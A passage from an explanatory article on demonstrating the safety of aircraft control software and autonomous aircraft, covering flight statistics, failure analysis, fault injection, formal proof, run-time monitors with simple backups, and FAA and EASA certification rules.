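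Ordinary flights are still useful evidence, because they quickly expose very bad designs. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types meet the claimed rate of at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new type would face a risk of about one in 1,000 of an accident on each flight.

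After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk falls to less than two in 10 million, because a bad type would almost certainly have crashed by then. But if the bad types crash only once in 100,000 flights, the same 1,000 flights reduce the risk by only about 1%. Mishandled rare faults produce crash rates closer to this lower rate.

Strigini also recommends backup claims, which are separate reasons to think the risk is moderate even if the main safety argument is wrong. For a small aircraft, a parachute that works without a diagnosis of the fault could support such a claim.

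Both calculations assume that each flight is an independent test. An aircraft that keeps flying the same route in good weather may largely repeat the same test.

According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), additional failure-free runs can eventually reduce confidence in the software if an assessor suspects that the runs are correlated, because repeating the same test would also produce a very long series of runs without failures. This effect disappears if the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no errors.

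Poor records can also make flights with faults look normal. Anyone counting normal flights from the Sriwijaya 737's maintenance log would have included all seven earlier flights with split thrust levers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends that when the data are uncertain, for example about which kinds of failure occurred, assessors use the lowest confidence compatible with that uncertainty.

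### Listing what can fail

Ordinary flights produce too few failures to study, so engineers start by listing the failures that could happen. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each component in turn, ask how it could fail and trace the effect on the aircraft. In a fault tree analysis, they start with a possible accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

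For example, an aileron might stop working if its hinge seizes or if both its actuators fail. If each actuator fails independently once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, or 10 times per billion hours. If the hinge seizes once in a billion hours, the total is about 11 failures per billion hours. This total leaves out any cause that nobody thought of.

Faults missing from the list can cause more crashes than all the faults on it. Suppose faults of all kinds occur once in 100,000 hours, the list covers 99% of them, and the software handles every listed fault perfectly. If half of the unlisted faults cause a crash, the aircraft crashes once in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the FAA's threshold rate. More tests of the listed faults wouldn't lower that rate.

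### Injecting faults

Fault injection tests how an aircraft responds to faults that engineers have already listed. Simulation is the cheapest form, because engineers can change an actuator's effectiveness or freeze a sensor in software and repeat the flight thousands of times. The number of combinations still grows quickly. Testing ten components, each with five kinds of fault at four levels of severity, in 50 flight conditions takes 10,000 runs, even with only one fault per run. At one minute each, running them one after another would take about a week.

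| Components faulty at once | Runs | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 1 week |
| Two | 900,000 | 1.7 years |
| Three | 48 million | 91 years |

With enough computers, even the runs in the last row are practical. But the faults in each run all start at the same moment, and varying the delay between them would multiply the number of runs again. The uncontained engine failure on Qantas 32 damaged about 650 wires, far more than any such table could cover.

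The chance of surviving a real fault depends on how often each kind of fault occurs, so it can be lower than the pass rate in these tests. If engineers test ten kinds of fault equally often and the software fails only on one kind, it passes 90% of the tests. But if that kind accounts for half of the faults in service, the software handles only 50% of real faults.

A simulation also contains its designers' assumptions about how the aircraft flies, and these can be wrong, as NASA found with its F-15.

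Test rigs replace part of the simulation with real equipment. Engineers connect the flight computers, and often the actuators and hydraulics, to a computer that simulates the aircraft's motion. They can then cut a wire, drain a hydraulic line or block a valve. A rig includes real friction, electrical noise and delays, including the kind of delay that contributed to oscillations on the F-15. The air loads and the aircraft's response still come from a model.

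Flight tests take place in real air, but engineers usually choose faults they can undo, as on the F-15 and the Minnesota drone. Such faults tend to be clean and sudden, whereas a real actuator may weaken over weeks or stick only when cold. Flight tests also provide small samples. Even if a detector caught every propeller loss in the 26 flights on which a quadrotor threw one off, it could still miss about one loss in nine over many more flights.

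### Proving properties of the software

A formal proof can cover every input, including combinations that no test would reach. For example, engineers can prove that mid-value selection tolerates any one faulty sensor out of three. That proof assumes the other two sensors work, so it did not cover the XL Airways flight, where two had frozen.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in general terms in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. Proofs can also contain mistakes, although a computer can check each step. In 2011, they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

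Proof is most useful for small, simple software, where engineers can reasonably argue that no errors remain. This is a different claim from a low failure rate, and it can be combined with one. If a complex main system has a simple backup, then under suitable conditions

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup contains an error)

If the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and engineers are 99.9% sure that the backup is free of errors, the pair fails at most once in 10 million hours. Neither number requires a billion hours of testing. However, the 99.9% is a judgement, and "free of errors" has to include being suitable for the aircraft after the fault.

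### Monitors that hand over to a simpler controller

A run-time monitor puts this idea into practice. While a complex controller, perhaps a trained neural network, flies the aircraft, the monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple backup could still recover from the current state. It switches to the backup just before recovery would become impossible. Engineers then need to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not everything the complex controller might do. The standards body ASTM first published a practice for this arrangement on drones in 2017.

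Suppose a drone must stay above a certain height. If it is descending at speed v, the switch takes t seconds and the backup can slow the descent at a rate a, the drone needs a height margin of

vt + v²/2a

A drone descending at 10 metres per second, with half a second to switch and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, needs a margin of 15 metres above the limit. If a weak motor reduces the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs 30 metres. A monitor that still uses the healthy value switches 15 metres above the limit, and the drone drops 15 metres below it.

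The monitor therefore also needs a diagnosis, or a margin wide enough for the worst fault it should cover. A wide margin causes unnecessary switches to the backup on flights without faults. The monitor also relies on sensors, which may be the faulty part, and the backup may have less information about the aircraft than the controller it replaces. In the earlier masking example, a backup whose integral term started at zero would drop the correction that was holding the wings level.

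### Certification rules

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) has been the US rule for airliners since 26 September 2024. It requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure. It also limits latent failures, which stay hidden until something else breaks. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show, among other things, that the combined probability of the hidden failures is no more than one in 1,000.

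After a jam, the same limit applies to any further failures that could prevent a safe landing. To address masking, the rule also requires the aircraft to alert the crew when the main controls are near the limit of their authority. EASA adopted similar limits on latent failures in January 2020. The FAA's guidance on how to do the analysis dates from 30 August 2024, according to NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B*.

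Powered-lift aircraft, which include many planned air taxis, take off vertically and cruise on wings. The FAA's *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, dated 18 July 2025, gives criteria for battery-powered designs of up to 12,500 pounds and six passengers. Because these aircraft have no operating history, the FAA expects at least 300 hours of reliability flying as a baseline, though it may accept rig and bench tests in place of some of those hours. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 300 hours, so the flying can reveal common problems but can't replace the failure analysis.

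The Air Current reported that a separate FAA policy on safety requirements for powered-lift aircraft slipped from the end of 2025 to mid-2026. The version the FAA then issued has four levels, based only on seats and weight. It drops a proposal for stricter requirements on aircraft that carry paying passengers, according to The Air Current.

Existing software certification traces each piece of code to a requirement, which works poorly for learned components such as neural networks because their behaviour is spread over their trained weights. In March 2024, EASA published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. The FAA's July 2024 roadmap separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, which are harder to certify because they change after testing. In November 2025, EASA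 proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

### What airline crews handle

The airliner rule requires warnings that let the crew correct a problem in time. On an aircraft without pilots, software has to correct it.

In 2013, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry reported, based on observations from the cockpit, that pilots manage aircraft malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights. The figure includes minor malfunctions, and nearly all of these flights end safely, so they count as normal in accident statistics. The safety record of airliners therefore depends partly on pilots handling faults, and using the same airframe and engines isn't enough to make an autonomous aircraft as safe.

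Serious faults are rare, but minor ones are common enough that ordinary flights provide useful evidence about them, so the exposure calculation applies mainly to serious faults. If Joby's Caravan had malfunctions as often as those airliners, it would have had about 80 in its 400 flights.

Regulators have been cautious about removing even one pilot. A research project for EASA, which reported in 2025, studied flights on which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The concerns included fatigue, pilot incapacitation, and the loss of a second person to cross-check decisions. Cross-checking does not always prevent errors, since the crews at Kegworth and on TransAsia 235 shut down the wrong engine despite having a second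 pilot. Still, an autonomous aircraft would have to replace both pilots, including their ability to respond to a fault that nobody anticipated.
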